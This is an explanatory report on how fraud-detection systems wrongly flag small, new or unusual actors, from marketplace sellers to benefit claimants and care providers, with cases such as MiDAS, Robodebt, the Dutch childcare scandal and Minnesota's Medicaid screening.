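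Frontier Economics, which evaluated the policy for the regulator, found that losses to these scams over Britain's main instant payment system fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, but losses fell most at the firms that previously had the most fraud. Some fraud may have moved to international payments, which the rule does not cover.

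That net benefit leaves out the harm to honest customers. Firms described more warnings, delays and questions, and one said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Some closed accounts, limited payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or refused applicants who looked too risky. None of them gave Frontier Economics comparable figures on false positives or delayed legitimate payments, so nobody knows how many honest people were affected. Frontier Economics concluded that the risk of customers losing access to banking was limited, partly because several large firms said they had not needed to change much. The ombudsman also received fairly few complaints about delays, and one firm said it now stopped fewer genuine payments than at first. Still, the changes firms described fit the formula's prediction of lower thresholds.

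Liability can also make the firm suspicious of the victim, because it doesn't have to pay if the claimant invented the scam. One interviewee described a victim whose bank treated her "as if she was a criminal".

Reimbursement keeps the firm's cost close to the victim's loss, whereas a fine can be much larger. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) examines fines on banks that fail to report money laundering. If a report costs a bank $50 and a missed case costs it $5,000, the bank should report any transaction with more than about a 1% chance of being criminal. If a fine raises the cost of a missed case to $500,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%. Takáts shows that excessive fines lead banks to report transactions that are less suspicious, so investigators can get more reports but less information. A report harms an honest customer less than a frozen account does, but it still puts them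 under official suspicion.

Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Banks filed more reports after inspections, especially when the authorities took further action, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. Pressure to find more crime therefore need not produce only false alarms, though inspectors can also criticise careless reporting, while fines for missed cases penalise only under-reporting.

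All these measures make missed fraud more expensive for institutions without changing what a false positive costs them. Making institutions pay for wrongful flags would push them to set a higher threshold for flagging.

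## Why small and unusual actors look suspicious to detection systems

A marketplace can apply the same rule to every seller and still wrongly flag small and unusual sellers more often than others. This happens for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same seller.

### Small samples

Suppose a marketplace flags any seller whose complaint rate rises above 5%. An honest seller whose customers complain about 1% of orders has about a 10% chance of being above this limit after ten orders (1 − 0.99¹⁰), because a single complaint makes the rate 10%. After 100 orders, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. After 10,000, it is practically zero, since the seller would need more than 500 complaints and would normally get about 100.

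Small samples also make dishonest sellers harder to detect. A seller who cheats one in ten customers has a 35% chance of completing ten orders without cheating anyone.

Amazon's *Order defect rate* describes a real limit of this kind. Sellers must keep the share of their orders that end in bad feedback, certain refund claims or certain card disputes below 1% over 60 days. The rule measures service, not fraud, but a breach can lead to restrictions on selling. It mentions no minimum number of orders, so a seller with 100 orders or fewer misses the target after a single bad order. In *Your account is at risk of deactivation*, Seller_oznmrPvkKs2Uo, who had started selling a month earlier, reported a defect rate of 100% after cancelling one order. Amazon's moderator explained that any defect matters a great deal when a seller has few sales, and advised watching the figure. Dorota makes about four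 sales in 60 days, so one unhappy customer would put her at 25%.

Visa (2025) avoids this problem by requiring a minimum count. In most regions, its monitoring programme identifies a merchant as excessive only if the merchant has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month and a high ratio of them to sales. The rule therefore doesn't flag a small merchant over a few fraud reports or disputes, but it also misses small merchants that are fraudulent.

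### Averaging towards the group

Another remedy is to combine a seller's own record with the average for a group, which statisticians call shrinkage. He and Loh use it at Grab because a driver with only two trips may show a suspicious signal on both by coincidence. In terms of complaints, their formula is:

estimated rate = (own complaints + M × group rate) ÷ (own orders + M)

One way to estimate a seller's complaint rate is to add a fixed number of imaginary orders to the seller's record, with complaints at the group's rate. If 100 orders are added and the rate across the marketplace is 2%, a seller with one complaint in ten orders gets an estimate of 2.7% instead of 10%. A seller with 1,000 complaints in 10,000 orders still gets 9.9%.

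The estimate depends heavily on which group the marketplace averages towards. If it averages new sellers towards other new sellers, whose complaint rate is 6%, a newcomer with ten perfect orders gets an estimate of 5.5%, which is above the 5% limit. The estimate falls to 5% only after 20 perfect orders, which would take Dorota ten months. Grab's method averages towards the rate for the whole platform and flags only drivers and merchants well above it, so shrinkage can only weaken a suspicion.

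Hull and Kolesár (2026) explain in *Shrink Responsibly* why shrinkage works well on average but not for everyone. When they estimated the effects of schools in a North Carolina district on test scores, shrinkage reduced the average squared error by 24% for elementary schools and 55% for middle schools. But it makes the estimate worse for a school whose true quality is far enough from the average. The break-even distance, in standard deviations of true quality, is √(2 + noise variance ÷ variance in true quality), which is about 1.7 if the two variances are equal and 3.3 if the noise variance is nine times as large.

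Shrinkage therefore gives a better estimate for most people with short records, even if they are fairly unusual. But for an honest member of a badly behaved group, it always pushes the estimate toward guilt. Only a longer record of their own can correct this, and a ban prevents them from building one.

### Thin records and missing documents

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how thin records affect the accuracy of American credit scores, using a panel of 50 million people's credit reports. The scores predict missed payments, not fraud, but the statistical problem is similar. On a standard measure of predictive power, the scores were 7% to 9% worse for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Differences in the credit files, such as few loans or a short history, explained about half of this gap. Training a separate model for each group hardly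 helped, because the data lacked the necessary information.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would roughly halve the disparities in approval rates. They also point out that people refused credit cannot build the history that would make their next score more precise. A language model may have a similar problem with a name it does not recognise.

Some applicants are stopped before they can be scored. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes AI agents that check identities for an American consumer credit product. Applicants needed a working phone number and email address for two-factor authentication. About one in nine had only one of these, typically because they had lost access to an old email account, and could not complete the process however creditworthy they were. The company considered building a separate route for them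 but found it too expensive for the product. Guda and colleagues call these applicants legitimate, though they never got far enough in the process for the company to check them.

Unusual paperwork also delayed even applicants who got in. For privacy and security, the AI model saw only certain fields extracted from each document. Cases that depended on anything else went to human review, which took up to a week. About four in five applicants got an answer the same day.

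In some countries, far more people lack conventional records. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) notes that researchers developed credit scoring for applicants with credit bureau files, payslips and bank statements. African digital lenders often use phone data and past small loans instead. This gives people without payslips a chance to qualify, but phone data introduce other errors.

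### Unusual behaviour

Anomaly detection looks for cases that differ from the usual pattern, so it can find a new kind of fraud before anyone has labelled examples of it. However, it measures how rare a case is rather than how dishonest it is. Other rules also make assumptions about what is normal. For example, some spread a benefit claimant's yearly income evenly over the year.

*PromoGuardian* (Li, Han et al., 2025) describes a system for detecting customers who abuse discounts at Meituan, a large Chinese shopping platform. It uses an autoencoder, a program that compresses each user's data and then tries to reconstruct it. The program learns to reconstruct common patterns well, so a large error suggests an unusual user. The system treats the 1.2% of users with the largest errors as likely fraudsters, because about 1.5% of Meituan's users are on its fraud list. Training also uses known fraudsters,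 so the error reflects more than how unusual a user is. But with a fixed percentage, the system would flag 1.2% of users even in a week without any fraud.

Large actors can be unusual too. Li and colleagues also tested two older methods that search for unusually dense clusters of purchases. In live use, their precision was 42% and 29%, and most of the false positives were legitimate dealers with many transactions. A large dealer probably has staff and sales records to explain the pattern. Dorota's eleven orders in two days were unusual only by her own standards, and the explanation for them was in a folk-music magazine.

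### Guilt by association

Once the Meituan system has its first suspects, it looks for users connected to them. It links two users if they bought the same product on the same day and share something else, such as the shop, the delivery details or the type of coupon. If a user's link to a suspect is strong enough, the system flags that user too.

In a test on two weeks of data, about 91% of the people a detection system flagged were fraudsters, and an estimated 8,431 were not. Li and colleagues examined the ten largest groups of wrongly flagged shoppers. In every group, fraudsters had been using the same shop as the honest shoppers. Of the honest shoppers, 92% had bought popular products that the fraudsters also wanted, and 79% had made fewer than five purchases, so they had little other behaviour to distinguish them from fraudsters.

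These mistakes did little harm because Meituan did not penalise people for their connections alone. It also applied separate rules based on how often each person bought and how much they spent, and rated only 479 of the wrongly flagged users as medium risk. But the difference between a bystander and a participant is not always clear, because organisers recruit friends, relatives and other ordinary customers, some of whom don't know that they are breaking the rules.

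Other suspicious signals at Grab can have innocent explanations, according to He and Loh. Families share devices, and some enthusiasts remove the manufacturer's restrictions from their phones. One such phone proves very little, but an innocent explanation is hard to find if 99% of 1,000 payments to one merchant come from such phones.

A system can also link a person to the wrong records. Kenyan phone companies resell numbers after a period of inactivity, and many lenders use phone numbers to identify borrowers. An engineering manager interviewed for *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) described numbers that had belonged to six or seven people, most of whom had used digital loans. A new customer who gets a resold number can therefore be linked to strangers' borrowing records.

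YouTube removes channels that it links to ones it has already terminated. According to PiunikaWeb's *YouTube AI error terminates Enderman channel* (2025), it removed a technology channel with over 350,000 subscribers in November 2025 because of a supposed link to a Japanese channel with copyright strikes. The technology channel's owner, known as Enderman, denied any connection and later got the channel back, as did a couple of others with the same complaint. YouTube then reviewed hundreds of social media posts about terminations, and PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* reports that it upheld the vast majority of the terminations, overturned a handful and found no bugs. This suggests such errors are uncommon among the complaints it examined, though YouTube was reviewing its own decisions.

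Copying can also create a false link. PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* describes a Pokémon channel, SplashPlate, that YouTube terminated in December 2025 for evading an earlier ban. Another channel had re-uploaded one of SplashPlate's videos with the watermark still on it, and YouTube apparently mistook the original creator for the copier.

### Warnings about software and websites

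Browsers and operating systems warn users about sites and programs that might be dangerous. Microsoft's SmartScreen, part of Windows, warns people when they try to run a downloaded program it does not recognise, and it is very unlikely to recognise an independent developer's first release.

Google Safe Browsing supplies lists of suspected dangerous pages to Chrome, Firefox and other browsers. Google compiles the lists using algorithms and user feedback, and acknowledges that it may flag a safe site by mistake. When that happens, the browser covers the page with a red warning, which most visitors won't click past.

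*Google flags Immich sites as dangerous* (Rasmussen, 2025) describes a case from October 2025 involving Immich, an open-source photo application that people can run on their own servers. Google flagged the team's preview sites, which were temporary copies of the application for testing changes, as dangerous. The warning then covered the whole domain, including internal services. The team needed a Google account to request a review. Google cleared the domain a day or two later, but the warning came back as soon as the developers created another preview site, so they decided to move the previews to a separate domain.

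Rasmussen does not know what triggered the warning but wonders whether Google thought the previews were imitating Immich's demonstration site. This is plausible because a phishing page also copies a familiar login page at an unfamiliar address. Self-hosted software produces many such copies for honest reasons.

Mastodon is a social network that runs on many independent servers. In November 2022, browsers began showing a "Deceptive site ahead" warning on a small Mastodon server that its operator ran for friends, according to *My experience being blocked by Google Safe Browsing* (2022). It can be hard to find out whom to ask for a correction. *False positive 'Deceptive Website' warning for personal domain* describes how the owner of a personal site requested a review from Apple, got no reply, and then learned that Safari uses lists from Google, Tencent and Apple.

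These are the owners' own accounts, and they do not show how often such errors happen.

### Hostile reports

User reports are valuable evidence. In the second half of 2024, reports that came mainly from drivers and dealers led Meituan's staff to 315 cases involving 5,373 fraudsters. But people with a grudge or a competing business can also file reports. A system that counts reports without checking whether the reporters are connected will treat one organised group as many independent sources.

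One hostile person may be enough to make a small actor look suspicious. Amazon's defect rate counts every one- or two-star rating as negative. If a seller has 50 orders in 60 days and no other defects, a single malicious rating raises the rate to 2%, twice the limit. With 10,000 orders, it would take 100 such ratings to reach 1%. In *Order Defect Rate exceeds 1%*, Seller_2od7KE69kYwe4, who sells expensive goods, complained that one or two negative ratings were enough to break the limit, but did not allege malice. Amazon does let sellers request the removal of incorrect feedback.

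### Learning from past suspicions

An institution mostly learns about the people it chose to investigate, a problem called selective labels. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 small and 10,000 established sellers, and 100 in each group are fraudulent. If it investigates a random 20% of the small sellers and 2% of the established ones, it finds on average 20 fraudulent small sellers and 2 fraudulent established ones.

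If the marketplace treats every seller it didn't investigate as honest, small sellers appear ten times as likely to be fraudulent. A model trained on these records will give small sellers higher fraud scores, so the marketplace will investigate more of them and record more fraud among them. The error disappears if the marketplace counts only the sellers it investigated, because 1% of them were fraudulent in both groups. In practice, though, investigators rarely choose sellers at random.

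*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) describes a trade-off between investigating the claims that look most suspicious from past experience and investigating others to learn. An institution that investigates only the most suspicious claims catches more known fraud in the short run, but it may never find out that it was wrong about a group. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that calculating accuracy only from observed outcomes can overstate it in exactly the cases that matter most, such as people denied bail who would not have reoffended.

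A new system can also inherit an old one's judgements. In a simulated company in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business data, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to decide which of 308 couriers were stealing orders. It built a model that learned mostly from an earlier risk engine's decisions to deactivate couriers. The model matched those past labels well, with an AUC of 0.93, but this score measured agreement with the company's earlier judgements as much as skill at finding thieves. Astra's note described the labels as proxies, not proof of intent. The instructions had recommended using the past decisions, so the test does not show that Astra would have chosen them unprompted.

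Li and colleagues report 93% precision for Meituan's live system, but this figure has a similar weakness. They counted a flag as correct if the platform's existing risk rules also rated the user as risky. If those rules too often rated some kind of honest customer as risky, the new system could repeat the mistake and still get a high score.

Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that past data alone cannot guarantee a low error rate today. The same records are possible whether today's automatic blocks are all right or all wrong. Deng's solution combines random audits with an explicit assumption about how fast error rates can change. In simulations on three public datasets, assuming error rates stayed constant, this provided enough evidence to automate 67% to 84% of decisions.

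### When new accounts really are riskier

New accounts often have higher fraud rates. Fraudsters can register them cheaply and in bulk, as they did in Grab's coupon case, where the platform confirmed thousands of fake accounts. Account age is therefore useful evidence, and a higher share of flags among newcomers may be justified.

The number of flags cannot show whether it is. Suppose a system flags 830 out of 10,000 new sellers and catches 90% of the fraud. There are two quite different possible explanations:

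| | New sellers commit more fraud | The system misjudges new sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent sellers | 820 | 500 |
| Correct flags | 738 | 450 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 4% |
| Wrong flags | 92 | 380 |
| Precision | 89% | 54% |

The marketplace could tell these cases apart by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the flagged newcomers. If about half turned out to be honest, roughly 380 flags would be wrong. That would put the false positive rate near 4%, since most new sellers are honest in either case. Doing the same for established sellers would show whether the rates differ. The marketplace would also have to investigate a random sample of unflagged sellers to check the assumed 90% detection rate.

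Even an accurate system can have a higher false positive rate for newcomers. Suppose 5% of new sellers and 0.5% of established ones are fraudulent, and the system flags anyone with more than a 50% chance of fraud. The other evidence must multiply the odds of fraud by more than 19 to flag a new seller, but by more than 199 to flag an established one. A coincidence that would not get an established seller flagged can therefore be enough to flag an honest newcomer.

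The marketplace can check whether the scores themselves are wrong by comparing new and established sellers who received the same score. If a smaller share of the new sellers turn out to be fraudulent, the system overstates newcomers' risk and needs correcting. If the shares are equal, the scores are accurate on average, and the marketplace has to decide how much of the burden of other newcomers' fraud it is fair to put on honest ones.

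These comparisons need evidence from outside the system that produced the flags. Blattner and Nelson found such evidence by checking whether people who were refused a mortgage had kept up payments on other loans, such as car loans. A marketplace could similarly check whether sellers it had banned later traded honestly elsewhere.

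## Benefit claimants and small providers accused by government systems

The best-documented cases of false accusation come from public programmes, because courts, auditors and inquiries have examined them in detail. The systems in Michigan and Australia used fixed rules and simple arithmetic, not AI, while the Dutch, British and Swedish authorities used machine learning to help choose whom to investigate.

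### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a $47 million computer system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) and laid off nearly its whole fraud investigation unit. Gilman (2026) explains in *Code and Consequences* how MiDAS searched six years of claims for discrepancies. It spread a claimant's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so someone who lost a job mid-quarter and truthfully reported no earnings after that would appear to be hiding income.

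MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many claimants had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to log in, and the agency did not write, email or phone to tell them about the questionnaire. If a claimant didn't reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS automatically recorded fraud. The agency stopped any benefits and demanded up to four times the original amount, plus interest. Its letters didn't give the facts behind the finding and often went to the wrong address, so most people learned of it after the 30-day appeal period had ended. The agency left more than 90% of calls to its help line unanswered.

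The 93% error rate usually quoted for MiDAS comes from a partial review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the state had re-examined only some of them. A federal appeals court, quoted by Gilman, put that number at just over 22,000. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes the final review, which covered every case from the period in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed.

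| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

About 30% of the findings stood overall, but only 15% of those the computer made alone did. Investigators did better, but the state still reversed almost half of the findings they handled. The comparison is an imperfect test of human review, since the cases sent to investigators may have been different from the start.

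In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to deceive anyone. These claimants were falsely accused of fraud, though they may still have owed the original overpayment. In other cases the claimant had done nothing wrong, because the wages an employer reported for the quarter were earned outside the weeks of the claim.

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), which allowed claimants to sue the state for damages, describes two of the people affected. Grant Bauserman collected benefits for about six months. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June and did not clear him until September. Teddy Broe missed the first notices because they went to an online account he no longer used. The agency billed him for more than $8,000, seized his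 tax refunds, and at first rejected his appeal as late. Both men eventually got their money back.

Many other claimants faced penalties of between $10,000 and $50,000, according to Gilman. The agency garnished wages, and some people struggled to find work because the fraud finding appeared on background checks. The state dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Gilman reports more than 1,000 bankruptcies in one passage and more than 11,000 in another, and some unemployed people would have gone bankrupt anyway, so it is hard to tell how many bankruptcies the accusations caused. The penalties the state collected rose from $3 million to $69 million a year. The state later refunded $20.8 million.

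### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia made the averaging mistake on a much larger scale in a government debt-recovery scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, that ran from 2015 to 2019. The scheme compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records usually covered a whole year. If someone could not produce old payslips to explain a difference, the system divided the year's income equally among the fortnights.

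Suppose a hotel worker earns A$20,800 in the first half of the year, or A$1,600 a fortnight. She then loses her job and claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The system spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$800 in each one, including those on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the system calculates that each payment was A$325 too high and bills her for A$4,225 that she doesn't owe.

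The tax office's figure for her income is correct, and the same calculation would be right for someone who earned A$800 every fortnight. The errors therefore fell on the people an unemployment benefit is meant for, those with irregular earnings. They included casual and seasonal workers, students with holiday jobs, and anyone who had recently found or lost work.

The system used no machine learning, and a clerk could do its calculation by hand. Before automation, staff made many of the checks themselves, including asking employers for records, which limited them to about 20,000 cases a year. The new system could start that many in a week because it left recipients to find the evidence.

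Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. Most of the demands claimed debts without formally accusing anyone of fraud. But the minister responsible warned on television that people who owed money might end up in prison, so recipients had good reason to feel accused. The royal commission that investigated the scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving demands.

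Officials defended Robodebt at the time by saying the first letters only asked for information. About 20% of the people who received them explained the difference and owed nothing, which the government presented as the system working properly. That is little evidence that the other 80% owed money, because some of them had only failed to find payslips from years earlier. The scheme also lost money, since it saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million by the royal commission's figures.

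### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud and ordered them to repay benefits and pay fines, which often came to thousands of euros. Gilman reports that the parents had to prove their innocence but could not find out why the authority suspected them or which document was missing. Some fell into poverty, and authorities took more than 1,600 children of affected families into care. That count does not show how many were taken because of the accusations. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

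From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications, with nationality as one of the inputs, and staff checked those with high scores. Two of the authority's other practices would have continued even if the model had been perfectly fair. Repayments depended on the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, not on the model, so a parent who had received €9,000 and failed to pay €200 of their own share of the fees could have to return the full €9,000. The authority also investigated entire childminding agencies and stopped payments to all the parents who used them.

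A parliamentary inquiry criticised the mistrust that came from assuming 80% of recipients were fraudsters. Such an assumption makes weak evidence look conclusive. Suppose a missing invoice is five times as common among fraudsters as among honest parents. If 80% of parents are fraudsters, a parent with a missing invoice has a 95% chance of being one, compared with about 9% if only 2% of parents are fraudsters.

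Gilman also cites a finding that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely as others to be flagged for fraud. This ratio counts all flags, so it does not show how much more often the authority flagged them wrongly.

### Risk models in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used automated scoring to select housing benefit claims for review. In 2024 the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained figures showing that about two thirds of the claims flagged as high risk over three years were legitimate. More than 200,000 people had faced a needless review. In the department's pilot, 64% of the high-risk claims were incorrect, compared with about a third in normal use. Incorrect claims included honest mistakes, so the share that were fraudulent was lower still.

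The DWP's machine-learning model for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, is better documented. It scores requests for advances, which are loans to live on until the first regular payment, and a member of staff reviews those with the highest risk scores. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 of the requests the model had referred, which saved less than £5 million, or at most about £710 per rejected request.

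The department had good reason to act. The National Audit Office found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims for advances, worth between £98 million and £147 million, in roughly 18 months after applications went online. The department put the annual loss at no more than £60 million by 2024-25, but credited most of the fall to controls other than the model. A spokesperson told Trendall that the model was "three times better at identifying fraud risk" and that people always make the final decision. The department didn't say what the model had cost.

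The department's own fairness analysis, published in July 2025, found that the model was more likely to refer foreign nationals than British ones, but that staff refused the same share of referred applications in both groups. Honest foreign applicants were therefore more likely to be referred than honest British ones. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 1,000 foreign applicants and 50 of every 1,000 British ones, and staff refuse 30% of each. Then 70 honest foreign applicants have to wait for a review, compared with 35 honest British ones, so the false positive rate is about twice as high for foreign applicants even though precision is equal.

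As with new sellers on a marketplace, such a gap can arise even if the scores are accurate. With age, however, the model was more likely to refer people aged 35 and over, but staff were less likely to find those referrals correct. That suggests the model overestimated older applicants' risk. The department admitted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it.

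These comparisons assume that staff decided correctly, but staff knew the model had flagged each case. The department could fully test for only one legally protected characteristic, age, because it lacked data on the others. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's complaint that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. The department also withheld details in 17 fields of its public record on the model, saying they could help fraudsters.

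### Sweden and Amsterdam

Sweden's social insurance agency used a machine-learning model to find suspicious claims for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. The highest-scoring claims went to investigators who could look through social media, request data from schools and banks, and question neighbours. In 2024 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed 2017 data on more than 6,000 people. The data included claimants chosen at random as well as those the model had selected, so the journalists could see how often the model flagged people who had done nothing wrong.

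They found that the model flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree more often than others, and was more likely to flag them wrongly. The agency replied that its system complied with Swedish law and that eligible applicants received their benefit whether or not the model had flagged them. But an eligible parent who is flagged can still go through an intrusive investigation before being paid.

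Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems from the beginning. According to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, the city built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 pieces of information and left out nationality, gender and age. The developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, and paid for outside advice.

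The first version of Smart Check still wrongly flagged foreign nationals more often than Dutch ones, even with nationality removed, because other facts about an applicant can be related to nationality. The developers then gave some past cases more weight in the training data, which greatly reduced the difference. But in a live pilot on about 1,600 applications in 2023, the system was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also did no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, so the city abandoned it.

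A correction that works on past cases may therefore fail on new applicants, and a small pilot can't precisely measure the new bias. The city at least found the problem before using the model on everyone.

The evidence about who bore the errors differs in strength from one system to another.

| System | Method | Flagged more often | Evidence of unequal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS and Robodebt | Fixed rules | People with uneven earnings | Strong: averaging is reliable only for steady earners |
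| Dutch childcare benefits | Rules and machine learning | Parents of foreign descent | The 3.52 ratio covers flagging only |
| DWP advances, by age | Machine learning | People aged 35 and over | Moderate: their referrals were less often correct |
| DWP advances, by nationality | Machine learning | Foreign nationals | Equal precision, but a higher share of honest people referred |
| Swedish child benefit | Machine learning | Women, people with a foreign background, a low income or no degree | Strong: random cases for comparison |
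| Amsterdam pilot | Machine learning | Dutch nationals and women | Moderate: a small live pilot |

### Care providers in Minnesota

Governments also screen the small businesses they pay to look after people. Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays care agencies for each service they claim for. In October 2025 Minnesota hired Optum, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, to screen claims for 14 services the state considered at high risk of fraud. The state had shut down one of the 14, a housing programme, because fraud in it was so widespread.

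Optum's *Phase 1 Summary Report* (2026) calls the screening "AI-enabled". An AI tool helped turn the state's written policies into database queries, which analysts then checked and revised. Optum ran 192 such analyses across the 14 services. According to *House Human Services Committee Hearing* (Connolly, 2026), a presentation by the state's deputy commissioner, Optum takes about five days to flag claims, and state staff take about five more to review each flagged claim. Staff then release the claim, ask for records, or refer it to the inspector general. Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Prepayment Review November 2025 roundtable* (2025) warned that claims might be paused for up to 90 days.

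On 30 December 2025, Minnesota suspended all payments for 14 Medicaid services, according to Minnesota Reformer's *DHS abruptly delayed all payments to providers of 14 Medicaid services* (2026). Providers had expected the state to hold only suspicious claims. AM Home Health Care, an agency with 45 clients, used its reserves for one payroll and could not guarantee the next. Some care workers stopped coming, and the owner tried to look after clients himself. Another provider took out a second mortgage to pay staff. Accessible Space, which had other sources of income, remained stable.

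The first round of screening found very little. Connolly said in January that the state had rejected about twenty claims. A later report from Minnesota Reformer (2026) put the number at more than 70, none of them flagged for fraud, when the state was processing about 100,000 claims every two weeks. Officials expected to catch more as the system matured. Connolly described the delay as a one-time step to make room for the reviews. The harm therefore came from how the state introduced the system, and would have happened even if all of Optum's flags had been correct.

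Optum also tested its analyses on old claims. More than 90% of those from autism centres for young children did not clearly match the state's policies. Prosecutors had charged several people with defrauding the programme, but flagging nine claims in ten can do little to identify the fraudulent ones. Even if the flags caught every fraudulent claim, a flagged claim would be at most 1.11 times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one (1 ÷ 0.9).

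The state did not present the 90% as a fraud rate. In Alpha News' *Third-party analysis flags 90% of past claims submitted to Minnesota autism program*, Connolly says the policies may be unclear or providers may need training in filing claims. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Quietly Releases Medicaid State Improper Payment Rates for 2025* (2026) notes that, across Medicaid, insufficient documentation accounts for the large majority of payments that federal reviewers class as improper.

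Optum's savings figures should be read with similar care. It found that $52.3 million of $9.4 billion in past claims, or about 0.6%, broke a clearly stated policy. The state might have saved a further $1.7 billion with better-written policies. Optum also credits the project with avoiding more than $165 million in costs, because inappropriate billing fell between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. But it delivered its first results on unpaid claims on the last day of the fourth quarter. The announcement may have deterred some fraud. Billing may also have fallen because the housing programme closed, or because some claims had not yet been filed, since providers have up to a year to file.

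In May 2026 Minnesota cut off more than 3,000 care providers after a separate review that did not use an algorithm. Under federal pressure, staff tried to recheck about 5,500 providers in four months by checking documents and making unannounced visits, a job that normally takes three to five years. KAXE's *MN resumes payments to most Medicaid providers cut off in anti-fraud effort* (2026) describes a group home that had sent in its application by March and was cut off on 31 May while still waiting for a decision. "They suspended our billing as if we were one of the fraudsters," its director said. By mid-June the state had resumed payments to 2,140 providers.

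The Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Corrective Action Plan (CAP) Timeline* (2026) shows that, at the end of October, 3,896 of about 5,600 providers had passed, 852 were still appealing, and 709 had been removed with no appeal left. Federal officials presented the removals as evidence of widespread fraud. The state replied that a provider can fail because of an incomplete form, and that more than half of those who had received a removal notice had since passed. It has also referred 379 providers of these services for possible prosecution in 2026, so it disputes how federal officials count fraud, not that fraud exists.

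Federal officials also say they have identified 870 Minnesota providers as high-risk, and have spoken publicly of using machine learning and AI. The state says that they have refused to share their criteria or evidence, and that it therefore can neither stop payments to those providers nor clear them. The federal government also paused $549.7 million in Medicaid funding for Minnesota between February and July, according to KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota* (2026), and the state has contested $519.2 million of that.

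In April 2026, a contractor for Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65, stopped payments to 447 hospices and 23 home health agencies. Duane Morris' *US Government Puts Fraud and Abuse Focus on Hospice Care in California* says the suspensions were reportedly based partly on AI-assisted reviews of billing data. Home Health Line's *CMS contractor suspending hospice payments based on discharge rates* (2026) says the contractor suspended payments to the hospices because of the share of patients who left alive. A high share can mean that a hospice enrolled people who were not dying. But a small hospice could have a high share by chance if a few patients improved or moved away. Industry experts did not know what rate had triggered the suspensions.

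Medicare payment suspensions generally last no longer than 18 months, though officials can extend them, according to Foley & Lardner's *Medicare Payment Suspensions Emerge as a Key Tool in Federal Anti-Fraud Efforts*. Few small providers could survive that long without their main source of income. In *Trusted providers are being unfairly swept up in Minnesota’s fraud crackdown*, Perry reports hearing of a provider that was $170,000 short of its payroll during Minnesota's much shorter payment delay. The provider expected to go out of business by Friday, but its bank needed three weeks to arrange a loan.

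## Businesses, sellers and creators cut off by banks and platforms

Banks and platforms can usually close an account without proving fraud, under terms the customer accepted. They rarely publish how often they were wrong, so the evidence is much thinner than for Michigan or Australia, and a lot of it comes from the companies themselves or the people they cut off.

### From an alert to a frozen account

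Banks must watch for money laundering, the disguising of where criminal money came from. Software typically compares a customer's payments with known criminal patterns and with what the bank expects from that kind of customer, and staff investigate the alerts. In Britain, staff who remain suspicious report the customer to the National Crime Agency. The bank asks the agency for consent before making a payment that it suspects involves criminal money. If the agency refuses, the money can stay frozen for 31 days, which the courts can extend to a maximum of 186.

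A bank may also freeze an account without suspecting a crime. The rules require it to stop transactions when it cannot complete its checks on a customer, for example because a document is missing.

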